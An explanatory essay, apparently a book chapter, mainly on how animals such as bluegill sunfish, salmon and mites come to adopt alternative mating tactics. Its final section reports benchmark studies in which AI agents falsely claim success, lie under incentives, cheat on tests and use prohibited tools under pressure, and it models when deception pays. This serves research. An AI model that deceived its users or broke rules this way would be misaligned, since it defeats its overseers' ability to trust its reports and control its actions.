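Neff (2004), in *Increased performance of offspring sired by parasitic males in bluegill sunfish*, fertilised eggs from the same females with sperm from both kinds of male. The cuckolders' young grew faster and larger while still living on their yolk. Because the mothers and the food were the same, Neff attributed the difference to the fathers' genes. In the lake, young from nests with more cuckolder offspring were also larger when they left the nest. Their larger size could make them up to three times as likely to survive attacks by *Hydra*, small tentacled animals that eat many newly hatched bluegills.

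Cuckolders' young also behave differently. In *Paternal genetic effects on foraging decision making under the risk of predation*, Lister and Neff gave hungry larvae a choice between a safe feeding area and a risky one, and cuckolders' young took fewer risks. This may help explain why they survived better in the later experiment.

However, a gene that makes a larva grow faster is not necessarily a gene for becoming a cuckolder. Gross's point about horned beetles and their large sons applies here. If every male matures early when he is large enough, fast-growing cuckolders will tend to have cuckolder sons without any allele for the tactic.

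In 2010, Taborsky and Brockmann thought a size threshold was likely, and Cornwell and Neff's measurements support it. Cuckolders were larger than parentals during their first two years, but not from the third year on. Cornwell and Neff conclude that a male must be large at age one to mature early. Their explanation resembles the threshold in coho salmon, whose fastest-growing juveniles return early as small jacks. In *Sneakers satellites and parentals*, Gross had already compared sunfish cuckolders with early-maturing salmon.

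The comparison also helps explain Neff and Lister's estimate. If the fastest-growing males become cuckolders, Gross's argument about jacks predicts that cuckolders have higher average fitness than parentals. A cuckolder would then be following a conditional strategy without making the best of a bad job.

This account has a gap, because Neff and Lister found no difference in growth between the two groups of young after two months. Cuckolders' sons may start larger but lose their lead before age one, when size matters. If so, they would be no more likely than parentals' sons to be large enough to mature early, and their fast growth in the first days would do little to predict which tactic they adopt.

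Pond experiments raise a more serious difficulty. Ehlinger, Gross and Philipp, in *Morphological and growth rate differences between bluegill males*, raised bluegill larvae to maturity in Illinois ponds whose average growth rates differed by up to tenfold. If males become cuckolders when they reach a certain size, ponds with faster growth should have produced more of them, but the share of males that became cuckolders was roughly the same in all the ponds.

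Growth did have a strong effect on parentals. In ponds where the fish grew faster, males were more likely to mature as parentals within their first year, whereas parentals in Lake Opinicon take about seven years. The age at which parentals mature is therefore highly flexible, even if whether a male becomes a parental or a cuckolder is not. As usual, cuckolders in the ponds had a different body shape from parentals, and their testes made up more of their body weight.

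We would expect a roughly constant share of cuckolders if the types were inherited and the ponds received similar mixtures of larvae. But a status rule like Gross's, with a threshold based on relative size, could also produce one. If the largest fifth of young males in each pond became cuckolders, fast growth throughout a pond would not change their number. Or nearly every male may have reached the minimum size even in the ponds with the slowest growth, and something else, perhaps an allele, determined which of them matured early.

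Feeding some males in a pond more than others would help separate these possibilities. If relative size matters, the well-fed males should become cuckolders more often, whoever their fathers are. If the types are inherited, fathers should affect which males become cuckolders more than food does. The half-sibling breeding experiments come closest to such a test, but Neff (2004) and Neff and Lister followed the young only through their early growth, long before any could have matured. Ehlinger and colleagues raised fish to maturity, but they compared ponds rather than the sons of different types of father.

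Genetic data from adults haven't settled whether the tactic is inherited. Partridge, MacManes and colleagues (2016), in *Brain Transcriptional Profiles of Male Alternative Reproductive Tactics and Females*, compared gene activity in the brains of the different male types and of females. This comparison can identify genes involved in courtship, sneaking or mimicry, but an adult's gene activity may be a result of his tactic rather than its cause. To show inheritance, researchers would have to find a DNA difference that predicts a young male's tactic before his body begins to change.

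The evidence leans towards a conditional strategy, mainly because of cuckolders' size early in life and their apparently higher fitness. But it is far weaker than the evidence from mites or dung beetles, where experimenters have changed the proportions of the forms by changing the conditions. In bluegill, the proportion of cuckolders did not change in the experiment that varied growth most widely.

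### How nest owners respond to cuckoldry

A parental male guards between 12,000 and 60,000 young for about a week without leaving to feed. If other males fathered many of them, he may do better to save his energy for a later brood. Suppose guarding saves 10,000 young but leaves him with 4,000 fewer young of his own in later broods. Guarding is then worthwhile only if he fathered more than 40 per cent of the current brood.

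He needs a way to judge his share. Neff tested two possible cues in experiments that Milius and a Macmillan biology textbook describe. In one experiment, he displayed four confined cuckolders at each of 34 nests during spawning. The confined fish could not fertilise eggs, but the nest owners later defended their eggs less vigorously. After the eggs hatched, the owners became fiercely protective again, apparently because they could now tell that the young were theirs.

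In the other experiment, Neff swapped some of the eggs between nests, which lowered each owner's actual paternity without showing him any cuckolders. The males did not seem to recognise foreign eggs, but they reduced their care once the eggs had hatched. The two experiments are convincing together because a general disturbance at the nest could explain reduced care in either one, but not why care recovered at hatching in one and declined in the other.

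In *Dynamic adjustment of parental care in response to perceived paternity*, Neff and Gross similarly report that parentals raise or lower their care as the signs of their paternity change. In *Perceived paternity affects parental care behaviour in bluegill sunfish*, Churchman, Hain and colleagues used both of Neff's cues and measured hormones as well as care. Two later papers by Churchman and colleagues, listed in Western University's *Publications*, indicate that prolactin helps adjust care and that 11-ketotestosterone, an important male hormone in fish, does not control the response.

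Some males even eat their young. In *Paternity and condition affect cannibalistic behavior in nest tending bluegill sunfish*, Neff found that parentals with fewer eggs seemed more likely to eat the whole brood, although the evidence for this was weak (P = 0.07). Males that kept their broods ate more eggs than hatched young.

These responses matter to cuckolders because their young depend on the nest owner, as his own young do. Suppose 1,000 young survive in a nest when the owner fathered them all, and the number that survive is proportional to the share he fathered.

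| Share of eggs that cuckolders fertilise | Young that survive | Surviving young of cuckolders |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 0 |
| 20% | 800 | 160 |
| 40% | 600 | 240 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 |
| 60% | 400 | 240 |
| 80% | 200 | 160 |

Once cuckolders fertilise more than half the eggs, stealing more leaves them with fewer surviving young as a group. An individual cuckolder can still gain, because other males bear most of the loss. Suppose cuckolders have already fertilised half the eggs and a newcomer fertilises another 10 per cent that would have been the owner's. The newcomer gets 40 surviving young, while the other cuckolders' total falls from 250 to 200 and the owner's from 250 to 160. Reduced care therefore makes cuckoldry less rewarding as it becomes more common, but doesn't necessarily deter another male from attempting it.

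A cuckolded owner's reduced care also affects the Gross–Charnov rule. If cuckolders fertilise 40 per cent of the eggs in one of two 1,000-egg nests and none in the other, they fertilise 20 per cent overall. But if the first owner's reduced care halves the survival of his brood, cuckolders father only 13 per cent of the surviving young. With 20 per cent of males on the cuckolder path, cuckolders' relative fitness falls from 1 to about 0.6. Neff and Lister measured survival in larvae that had no father guarding them, so the difference they found doesn't include this loss.

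Two other effects may offset some of the damage. Neff (2004) notes that females don't appear to avoid cuckolders and may even release more eggs when one is present. Cuckolders' young also grow faster, which may improve their survival after they leave the nest. The overall effect on cuckolders' fitness therefore depends on how sharply parentals reduce their care in the wild.

Besides getting a satellite into the nest, female mimicry may protect his young after spawning. A nest owner that sees a sneaker dart in has evidence that some of the eggs aren't his, but one that mistakes a satellite for a female has no such warning. The protection would be brief, though, because parentals can judge their paternity once the eggs hatch, whether or not they noticed the deception.

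## When selection favours a fixed type over a flexible rule

Inherited types and conditional strategies are the two ends of a range. Many animals respond to a cue such as food or body size but inherit different rules for responding to it. *Spatial structure could explain the maintenance of alternative reproductive tactics* (Sadiq, Bhat and colleagues, 2024) calls the division into genetic and conditional tactics controversial for this reason. A species' place in that range should depend on how well a cue predicts the conditions an animal will meet, and on how much being flexible reduces the animal's survival or reproduction.

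### Inherited thresholds

The environmental threshold model describes the cases in between. Each male inherits a threshold and develops one tactic if the cue he experiences is above it and the other if it is below. Many genes of small effect usually influence the threshold, so it varies among males much as height does.

Suppose that each male beetle in a population grows horns only if his body is longer than a threshold, which is 9 mm for a quarter of the males, 10 mm for half and 11 mm for the remaining quarter. No 8.5 mm males have horns, but 25 per cent of 9.5 mm males, 75 per cent of 10.5 mm males and all 11.5 mm males do. Each male follows an all-or-nothing rule, yet the proportion of males with horns rises gradually with body length.

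According to Taborsky and Brockmann, who draw on a 1990 model by Hazel and colleagues, the evolution of thresholds depends mainly on how often males experience each level of the cue and how each tactic's fitness changes across those levels. If food were so plentiful that every beetle grew longer than 11 mm, they would all have horns and selection could not favour one threshold over another. Inherited differences in threshold would stay hidden until food became scarce.

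Gross assumed that all males share one rule. In *The status of the conditional evolutionarily stable strategy*, Tomkins and Hazel (2007) found shortcomings in both his model and Shuster and Wade's critique of it, and turned to threshold models instead. Taborsky and Brockmann cite them for the point that a switchpoint can evolve only if males inherit different switchpoints. If every male shared the same rule, the population could not adapt when a new predator made fighting more dangerous.

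Most of Gross's model still holds despite this criticism. The best threshold is still the status at which the two fitness curves cross, and the tactics' average fitnesses can still be unequal. A population would become genetically uniform if selection had time to remove every inferior threshold, but selection against small errors is very weak. In the earlier example, where a fighter of status s has 4s offspring and a sneaker has one, males that switch at the ideal status of 0.25 average 2.125 offspring. Males that switch at 0.20 average 2.12, about 0.2 per cent fewer.

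Smallegange, Rhebergen and Stewart (2019), in *Understanding condition-dependent male dimorphisms*, therefore separate the question of why both forms persist from that of why genetic variation persists. They list weak selection and balancing selection, which actively maintains several alleles, as possible reasons for the genetic variation.

Inherited differences can be large, as in Atlantic salmon. Some males mature in their home stream as "parr" weighing 10 to 150 grams and sneak fertilisations. Others go to sea and return weighing 1 to 10 kilograms to fight for females. Lepais, Manicki and colleagues (2017), in *Genetic architecture of threshold reaction norms for male alternative reproductive tactics*, raised families in a semi-natural river and found that the proportion of males maturing early ranged from 10 to 93 per cent between families. They attributed 90 per cent of the variation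 to genes, with a plausible range of 64 to 100 per cent. One region of a chromosome accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the threshold. The 90 per cent applies only to fish in that river, and genes would probably have explained less if some families had grown up in much colder or poorer water.

*Genetic variation in threshold reaction norms* compared crosses within and between salmon populations under the same conditions. Hybrids began to mature as parr at growth rates between those of the parent populations, as we would expect if many genes each shift the threshold slightly. Thresholds may also vary within a population. In *Influence of individual body size and variable thresholds*, Aubin-Horth and Dodson (2004) found that sites with larger young salmon did not always have a higher proportion of mature parr.

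An extreme enough threshold would be hard to tell from an inherited type. If a family's threshold were lower than any growth rate its sons could experience, all of them would mature early in any river. The family in which 93 per cent of sons matured early was already close to this.

Thresholds also weaken the link between conditional tactics and unequal fitness. In *The evolution of alternative mating strategies in variable environments*, Hutchings and Myers propose that negative frequency dependence acting on inherited thresholds can keep the salmon tactics equally successful across a range of ages at maturity and levels of competition.

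### Genetic differences between fighters and scramblers

The bulb mite *Rhizoglyphus robini*, in which better food produces more fighters, is a more confusing case. Estimates of the heritability of the male forms run from 0.18 to more than 1, although a true heritability cannot exceed 1. In selection experiments, the model correctly predicted how the threshold shifted when researchers selected against fighters, but not when they selected against scramblers.

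In *The role of genetic diversity in the evolution and maintenance*, Stewart, Draaijer and colleagues (2019) tested whether fighters are genetically more diverse than scramblers. They expected this because animals that carry two different versions of many genes are often in better condition, and mites in better condition tend to become fighters. They examined six variable DNA markers in 231 mites from laboratory populations fed either yeast, a rich food, or oats, a poor one.

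The result was the opposite of what they expected. On rich food, the average fighter had two different versions at 33 per cent of the markers and the average scrambler at 48 per cent. On poor food, the figures were 39 and 58 per cent. The two forms also differed in which versions they carried, and this difference was about three times as large on rich food as on poor food. If food and chance alone decided which males became fighters, the two forms should have been genetically similar within each population, so the differences suggest that genes matter too.

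However, about 26 per cent of the fighters' marker readings were missing, compared with 4 per cent of the scramblers'. On poor food, the figures were 34.5 per cent and zero. The researchers had also used a different method to extract DNA from scramblers because they are small. When DNA amplifies badly, a reading can miss one of a mite's two versions of a marker and make the mite seem less genetically diverse than it is. Stewart and colleagues repeated the analysis with random samples of 30 mites from each group, which corrects for unequal sample sizes but not for misread markers. The markers also don't show which genes affect the threshold or how much it varies.

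### Tree weta that stop growing early

The Wellington tree weta (*Hemideina crassidens*) is a flightless New Zealand insect in the same order as crickets. Males with large jaws fight over tree cavities where females shelter. Males with small jaws seem to sneak into the cavities or search the foliage for unguarded females, and medium-sized males may either fight or sneak.

Kelly (2024), in *Alternative mating strategies in the Wellington tree weta expressed via genetic polymorphism*, tested whether males inherit the age at which they stop growing. He collected 35 females, let them lay about 200 eggs, and reared each of the young in its own container, with the same temperatures and light and unlimited food. An instar is a growth stage between moults. All the females matured at the tenth instar. Nine males matured at the eighth, and the rest split about evenly between the ninth and tenth. Average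 head length, including the jaws, was 17.8 mm in males that matured at the eighth instar, 21.4 mm at the ninth and 25.4 mm at the tenth.

Kelly concluded that male jaw size doesn't depend on condition or environment and that the forms are a genetic polymorphism. The experiment shows only that males can develop into all three forms without differences in food or temperature. It had only one environment, so it can't show which forms the same males would have developed into on a poor diet. Kelly also didn't record which mother laid which egg, so there is no evidence that brothers resemble one another. The males may have differed because some mothers laid better-provisioned eggs, or because they inherited different thresholds, which would also make them mature at different instars under identical conditions.

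Kelly also measured how long the males lived, to see how the forms might reach equal fitness. The smallest males matured first, after 266 days compared with 295 for the largest. Maturing early could make up for having fewer mates if it gave them longer to breed, but their adult lives were the shortest on average, at 459 days, compared with 503 for medium-sized males and 493 for the largest.

Kelly reports very strong evidence for these differences in adult lifespan, but his statistical model assumes that the lifespans of males of one form typically differ from their average by about 22 days, while his standard error for the largest males implies about 94 days. A simpler calculation from his figures shows that the smallest males lived 34 days less than the largest on average, with a standard error of 31 days, so the difference could easily be due to chance. It is unknown whether the smallest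 males make up for their disadvantage in another way, such as by fertilising more eggs per mating.

### What a flexible rule has to earn

Suppose an animal will meet one of two equally common conditions as an adult, such as many rivals or few. It has two offspring if its tactic matches the condition and one if it doesn't. An inherited type matches half the time, so it averages 1.5 offspring.

A flexible animal uses a cue that is right with probability a, and being flexible costs it c offspring. Its average is

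2a + 1(1 − a) − c = 1 + a − c.

A flexible individual does better than the inherited type if a is greater than 0.5 + c. When c is 0.2, a flexible individual has 1.6 offspring if its cue is right 80 per cent of the time, which is more than the inherited type has. If the cue is right only 60 per cent of the time, it has 1.4, which is fewer.

Selection is less likely to favour flexibility when one condition is much more common. If that condition occurs 90 per cent of the time, a type fixed for it has an average payoff of 1.9. An animal that followed a cue with 80 per cent accuracy would average 1.8, even with no penalty for being flexible.

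A cue can also go out of date while the animal is developing. Suppose the cue is right 90 per cent of the time when a male commits himself to a tactic, but the conditions change before he breeds in a quarter of cases. He ends up matched if the cue was right and the conditions held, or if the cue was wrong and they changed:

0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70.

A penalty of 0.2 lowers his average to exactly 1.5, which removes his advantage over the inherited type. This matters for beetle horns, which a male has to grow before he meets his rivals, but it matters little for a guppy that can start sneaking as soon as it sees a predator.

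Taborsky and Brockmann expect tactics to be fixed for life mainly where conditions rarely change within a lifetime, or where they change so unpredictably that good information is unavailable or too hard to get. They noted in 2010 that nobody had yet tested these predictions. A fixed tactic need not be inherited, because if conditions last a lifetime, a male can do well by reading a cue once when he is young.

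Inheritance has a particular advantage when the young face the same conditions as their parents, because the allele then works as a cue. Suppose the two conditions are two habitats that raise equal numbers of young. The young inherit their parent's type, and one in ten moves to the other habitat before breeding. Selection in each habitat favours the matching type, while the newcomers mostly carry the wrong one. The matching type settles at about 82 per cent of the animals in each habitat, so the allele is right 82 per cent of the time. Unlike the allele, a flexible rule carries a fitness penalty, so it could spread only if its accuracy minus that penalty was higher than 0.82. If half the young moved, the allele would carry no information and the inherited types would average 1.5 again.

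Inherited types also adjust slowly, because their shares change only through births and deaths, whereas flexible animals can change tactics within a generation. In side-blotched lizards (*Uta stansburiana*), this can produce repeated cycles in the shares of three male types. Orange-throated males hold large territories and father some young with the mates of their blue-throated neighbours. Yellow-throated males sneak matings with females in the orange males' territories, and blue males guard their own mates. In a model, the three types rise and fall over about six years. When researchers altered the proportions of the types in six populations, the common ones lost fitness relative to their rivals, as negative frequency dependence requires.

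### Fig wasps with little to go on

The value of a local cue may help explain why fig wasps differ. In the Australian species *Pseudidarnes minerva*, wingless males mate with females inside the fig where they developed. Winged males fly out and mate with females that left their own figs unmated. The biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed that two alleles determine the forms. The two forms should have equal fitness when the proportion of males with wings matches the proportion of females that leave unmated, because winged males compete for those females.

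Cook (2021), in *Sexual selection on population-level mating opportunities drives morph ratios*, tested this with 114 occupied figs from Sydney. Of the 80 males, 67 (84 per cent) had wings. About 83 or 84 per cent of females (the paper gives two counts) came from figs with no wingless male and so probably left unmated. Cook's method could miss figs that contained only wingless males, but allowing for them lowers the winged share only to 79 per cent, still not significantly different from the share of unmated females. The match was much poorer in an earlier sample, where 77 per cent of males had wings and 42 per cent of females were unmated. Cook attributes this to sampling problems, as the data were collected for another purpose.

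The proportion of winged males also did not vary with the number of wasps in a fig, as it might if males responded to local mating opportunities. But this test was weak, because Cook found only 13 wingless males and 85 per cent of the occupied figs held one to three wasps. The match between males and unmated females also cannot show that the forms are inherited, because a conditional rule could produce the same proportions across a population.

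In another fig wasp, *Otitesella pseudoserrata*, the evidence suggests that males follow a conditional rule. The species has two wingless male forms, one larger and more combative, the other smaller and more likely to disperse. Cook reports that Pienaar and Greeff found the forms so well matched to the mating opportunities in individual figs that separate alleles could hardly explain it. They argued that inherited forms were unlikely to last in other fig wasps either, because mating opportunities fluctuate too much between generations. Cook considers this conclusion premature, since fig wasps have evolved different male forms several times and may not always use the same mechanism.

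One possible explanation is that *P. minerva* has no good cue. A mother seems to lay only one or two eggs in a fig, and she probably can't predict how many other females will lay there later. Nobody has tested this. A conditional rule with an evolving threshold can adapt to each local patch only if young wasps or their mothers have reliable information about the patch. This is a weakness in another argument that Cook describes, which is that inherited types should be rare because conditional rules can adapt in this way.

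### Models in which both persist

The calculation with cue accuracy treats payoffs as constant, so either the fixed type or the flexible rule replaces the other. Both can persist if a tactic becomes less rewarding as more males use it. In *Evolution of alternative mating tactics*, Plaistow, Johnstone and colleagues (2004) modelled males that either held territories or sneaked matings. Some males inherited a single tactic, and others were conditional. They varied the fitness penalty for flexibility, the limits on it, the share of matings that sneakers obtained, and the mating skew (how unevenly males share the matings). If flexibility carried any penalty or limit, conditional males never entirely replaced the others, and the population often settled at a mixture.

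To see how this can happen, suppose that males are interchangeable and that there are two equally common kinds of season. Guarding and sneaking yield the same number of offspring per male when 20 per cent of males sneak in one kind of season, and when 60 per cent do in the other. A sneaker has 0.1 fewer offspring than a guarding male if the share of sneakers is 10 percentage points above that season's break-even level, and 0.1 more if it is 10 points below.

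If all the males were flexible, they would switch until 20 or 60 per cent of them were sneaking, and guarding and sneaking would then be equally rewarding. A male that always guarded or always sneaked would get the same reward as the others without the loss of fitness that flexibility causes, so fixed males would spread. Flexible males regain an advantage only when there are too few of them to make the two tactics equally rewarding each season.

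| Cost of flexibility | Flexible males | Males that always sneak | Males that always guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 32% | 24% | 44% |
| 0.05 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| 0.10 | 0% | 40% | 60% |

If flexibility lowers a male's fitness by 0.05, for example, 30 per cent of males sneak in one kind of season and 50 per cent in the other. A flexible male avoids a loss of 0.1 in half the seasons, an average benefit of 0.05, which exactly offsets the reduction.

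This example leaves out differences in strength. In Gross's model, weak males gain by sneaking and strong males by fighting even when the population is in balance, so a flexible male still benefits from matching his tactic to his status. Fixed types would not necessarily spread even if flexibility slightly reduced a male's fitness. So the result that conditional males never take over completely probably depends on how much males differ and how well they can judge their own status.

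Plaistow and colleagues found that conditional males were most common at intermediate levels of mating skew. These males were rare or absent when skew was extremely high, or when flexibility was limited, greatly reduced fitness or brought little benefit. From limited data, the researchers thought high skew was probably the most important reason for inherited types in nature. The marine isopod, whose harems vary greatly in size, fits this idea, but too few species have been studied well to establish the pattern.

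Engqvist and Taborsky (2016), in *The evolution of genetic and conditional alternative reproductive tactics*, used simulations to study when different tactics evolve. Inherited tactics that were fixed for life evolved when large males had a strong competitive advantage but something else reduced the benefit of growing large. For example, growth could be demanding, or males could face a risk of death that increased with age regardless of their size. Selection then favoured males that grew large and males that stayed small over those in between.

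Bluegill sunfish seem to meet these conditions, since many parental males die before they are large enough to breed. The model therefore gives some reason to think bluegill tactics may be inherited, although other evidence suggests a conditional strategy.

Flexible tactics also evolved in many of the simulations, but under considerably different conditions. Inherited and conditional tactics emerged and persisted together in what Engqvist and Taborsky call a restricted but relevant range of conditions. Engqvist and Taborsky also suggest why alternative tactics are especially common in fish. Many fish keep growing after they start to breed, so the males competing at any one time vary more in size than in animals that breed only at their final size.

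The two models make different predictions about how common mixtures should be. In Plaistow and colleagues' model, any loss of fitness from being flexible keeps some fixed males in the population, while in Engqvist and Taborsky's model, mixtures occur under a narrower set of conditions. This may be partly because Plaistow and colleagues assumed that both tactics already existed, whereas Engqvist and Taborsky also modelled how they arise. Measuring how much fitness real animals lose by being flexible would help decide between the models.

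Taborsky and Brockmann write that populations frequently contain both conditional and fixed tactics, but they cite a model by Plaistow and colleagues, so the claim rests more on theory than on observation. The swordtail *Xiphophorus multilineatus* is a likely example. *Evidence for tactically antagonistic selection on body size and the sword* describes courter males, whose behaviour is fixed, and sneaker males, whose behaviour is flexible.

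In the related *X. nigrensis*, a series of alleles on the sex chromosomes influences the size at which a male matures, and he grows little afterwards. Small males mate by stealth and force, at least when larger competitors are present. Genes therefore strongly affect body size, while the fish around a small male may affect how he behaves. Social status may also influence the age at which males mature. Independent ruffs that have not yet won a court are a similar case.

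### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers can distinguish inherited types from a threshold that all males share, and from thresholds that differ between families, by making crosses, changing conditions and measuring fitness.

| Test | Inherited types | One shared threshold | Different inherited thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the forms and rear all the young alike | Sons show Mendelian ratios | Families differ only if their sons differ in status | Families differ by degrees, even among sons of equal status |
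| Rear brothers in good and poor conditions | The proportions of the forms stay the same | The proportions change, and all families switch at the same status | The proportions change, and families switch at different statuses |
| Compare the two tactics' fitness | Lifetime averages are equal | Fitness is equal at the switchpoint, though averages may differ | Fitness is equal near the typical threshold, though averages may differ |

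Crosses gave clear answers in ruffs, but family patterns can mislead without controlled rearing. In smallmouth bass, Wiegmann and colleagues estimate that 37 to 44 per cent of sons use the opposite tactic to their fathers. A researcher who expected sons to resemble their fathers might conclude that heredity played no part, although sons' size depends on when their fathers spawned.

Changing the conditions is the most direct test of flexibility. Emlen, in *The roles of genes and the environment in the expression and evolution* (2008), describes how genetically similar animals, such as siblings, adopt different tactics when they develop under different conditions. Tree weta still need to be tested this way. Kelly's conclusion would be much stronger if brothers matured at the same instar on both rich and poor diets.

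However, the conditions have to vary widely enough to cross the threshold. A beetle that grows horns only if it reaches 10 mm will be hornless on either of two diets that produce bodies of 7 and 8 mm, so an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the form was inherited.

A male's tactic can also depend on his mother. In the bee *Centris pallida*, large males patrol the places where females emerge and fight over the females, while small males hover nearby and have much less success. A son's size depends on how much food his mother provides, so a small male may be making the best of a disadvantage that resulted from how she divided food among her young. Experimenters who varied only the adult males' surroundings would miss her influence.

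Fitness at the switchpoint is the hardest thing to measure. In the pheromone experiment on mites, the fitness curves of fighters and scramblers crossed as population density changed. But *Fitness consequences of threshold trait expression subject to environmental cues* found no such crossing for body size. Larger males of both forms had higher fitness, and the two forms' curves did not differ significantly.

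The curves can cross even if being large helps both forms. Experiments found that larger parr salmon were more successful at sneaking, although biologists had once assumed that small size helped. Taborsky and Brockmann explain that small males may still do better by sneaking and large ones by fighting, as long as extra size benefits fighters more than sneakers. The mite experiment did not detect this difference in benefit, so it does not explain why heavier juveniles are more likely to become fighters.

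## Do AI agents deceive as a fallback, and do weaker agents do it more?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Agents sometimes report work they haven't done. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to download a file, gets an error because the file doesn't exist, and tells the user that the download succeeded.

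Fallback deception is deception that an agent uses when it expects honest means to fail. Agents that deceived mainly in this way would be more like small beetles, which sneak because they would lose a fight, than like ruffs that inherit a female-like form. Whether weak agents deceive more than strong ones is a separate question, and the answer depends on what "weak" means.

### Translating the biological terms

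| In animals | In AI agents |
|---|---|
| Inherited rule (strategy) | The model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that shape all its responses |
| Tactic | What the agent does in one run, meaning one attempt at a task |
| Status | The chance of succeeding honestly |
| Fitness | Continued use or copying of the model |

All copies of a model have the same weights, so a thousand runs of one model are like a thousand animals with identical genes. If some runs deceive and others don't, the difference must come from circumstances or chance.

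Chance matters because language models usually pick their words partly at random. An agent that deceives in four out of ten identical runs has something like a mixed strategy, and Gross knew of no proven example of one in animal reproduction. An average deception rate of 40 per cent over many tasks doesn't show whether an agent behaves this way, because it could deceive every time on 40 per cent of the tasks or 40 per cent of the time on every task. Researchers would have to repeat each task many times to find out.

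The weights are also only part of the rule, because written instructions from developers and users can drastically change an agent's behaviour without changing the weights. An animal's surroundings influence its tactic too, but nobody gives it new instructions.

Fitness is the hardest term to apply to AI agents, because a run has no offspring. Developers and users keep or drop a model according to its record over many runs, so the average success of its whole rule matters, as in Gross's model. Deception could therefore persist even if deceptive runs succeeded less often than honest ones, as long as honest work would have done even worse in the situations where the agent deceived. But unlike natural selection, developers select deliberately, so they can look for deception and train a model against it even when it improves the model's results.

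### Deception, error and cheating

Searcy and Nowicki's definition of animal deception is fairly easy to adapt to AI agents. An agent deceives when it makes a false or misleading report, the information available to it contradicts that report, and being believed would help it achieve its goal. The definition doesn't require conscious intention, either in an agent or in a bluegill satellite.

The second condition separates deception from error, and two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) check it directly. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) pressure a model to say something false, then ask it neutral questions about the same fact to establish what it treats as true. They count a statement as a lie only if it contradicts an answer the model gives consistently without pressure. They build the intention to mislead into the scenarios and do not test for it separately.

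*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) applies a similar check to customer service. Before each conversation, the model has to recognise a relevant fact, such as that the customer is entitled to a refund. It then talks to the customer with a private business incentive to deny the refund, but no instruction to lie. Among 18 models, some rarely made false claims under the incentive alone, while others made them in several kinds of business.

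Without such checks, a false statement is hard to interpret. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that in games where agents make public promises, most models broke promises without noting in their written reasoning that they were doing so. The reasoning may be incomplete, but a broken promise alone is still weak evidence of deception.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines cheating as improving a test result by exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods. An agent can cheat without deceiving anyone, for example by openly editing a file it was told to leave alone. It deceives if it then presents the result as honest work. Several of the best-known experiments measure only the cheating.

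### When deception pays

Suppose that success is worth 1 to an agent and honest failure is worth 0. Honest work succeeds with probability p. Deception succeeds with probability d, and otherwise the agent is caught and loses k. Honest work is then worth p on average and deception is worth d − (1 − d)k, so deception pays when

p < d − (1 − d)k.

The right-hand side is the switchpoint. If k = 1, the switchpoint is 0.2 when deception succeeds 60 per cent of the time and 0.6 when deception succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

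| Agent and task | p | d | Switchpoint | What pays more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less capable model, ordinary task | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Honesty |
| Less capable model, hard task | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Deception |
| More capable model, ordinary task | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Deception |
| More capable model, easy task | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Honesty |

A more capable model is more likely to succeed honestly at the ordinary task, but it also has more reason to deceive because its false reports are more convincing. A less capable model therefore won't necessarily deceive more.

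A harder task lowers p, which gives the same model more reason to deceive if deception stays equally easy. But a harder task can also be harder to fake. In that case d falls too, and the model could have either more or less reason to deceive.

An agent in a losing position may have both a low p and little left to lose. Suppose the less capable model faces an ordinary task, but being caught would be no worse than the defeat it already expects, so k = 0. The switchpoint then rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and deception becomes the better option even though p is still 0.3.

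Pressure and rewards can also make deception the better option without changing the chance of honest success. If the less capable model loses 0.5 when honest work fails, instead of nothing, honest work is worth p − 0.5(1 − p), and the switchpoint rises from 0.2 to about 0.47. If success is instead worth 2 rather than 1, the switchpoint rises to 0.4.

These calculations show when deception would benefit an agent, but they don't predict whether it will deceive. A model trained to avoid lying may stay honest well below the switchpoint. Ren and colleagues asked models to choose between outcomes and found that those which favoured honest outcomes more strongly also lied less under pressure.

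### The same model in different situations

DecepEval provides the clearest evidence that deception is conditional, because it compares the same model on two versions of the same task. Xu and colleagues built 1,532 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the neutral version contains routine instructions, and the other adds one of four kinds of inducement: pressure (such as a threat of replacement), an incentive (such as a reward), an opportunity (such as weak checking) or a conflict between goals. The facts, files and tools are the same in both versions.

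The researchers tested nine recent models on three kinds of task and used another model, Claude Fable 5, to judge whether each run was deceptive. Its judgements matched those of human reviewers in 97 of 100 sampled runs.

| Kind of task | Average deception rate, neutral | Average deception rate, with an inducement |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the results | 10% | 51% |
| Coding | 10% | 37% |
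| Long tasks with changing information | 31% | 87% |

Every model deceived more when given an inducement, in all three kinds of task. Grok 4.5's rate rose most, from 3 per cent to nearly 100 per cent on long tasks. The tool-use and long-task figures measure deception, but the coding figure also includes exploiting the tests, so it partly measures cheating.

This is strong evidence for a conditional rule, since the weights were the same in both versions. But it isn't evidence for fallback deception, because the chance of honest success was also meant to be the same. The inducements changed the stakes, the chance of getting caught or the agent's goals. Some of the neutral tasks also included tools that always failed, yet the average deception rate for tool use was only 10 per cent, so failure alone doesn't seem to be enough to cause deception in most cases.

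In the tool-use tasks, incentives produced the most deception in eight of the nine models, and pressure produced the least in seven. If agents deceived mainly out of something like desperation, we might expect the opposite. However, the researchers had no common scale for the strength of threats and rewards.

More inducements didn't always produce more deception. Claude Opus 5 deceived in 58.7 per cent of runs with an incentive alone, but in only 19.3 per cent when the researchers added pressure, conflict and opportunity. Explicit refusals rose from 24.2 to 57.0 per cent. Xu and colleagues suggest that combining inducements makes the invitation to deceive more obvious, which triggers the model's safety training. This explanation is tentative because they tested only one model and added the inducements in a fixed order. Still, a rule that responds only to payoffs would not easily produce this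 result.

### When the honest route is closed

In other experiments, agents cannot succeed honestly. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents two simulated tools for completing a task. The safe tool always returned an error. The other worked, but the instructions prohibited its use and explained the harm it would do. The agents then received up to 12 increasingly urgent messages about things such as deadlines, money or their own replacement.

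Across 12 models, agents used the prohibited tool in 18.6 per cent of scenarios before any pressure and in 46.9 per cent by the end.

| Model | Before pressure | By the end |
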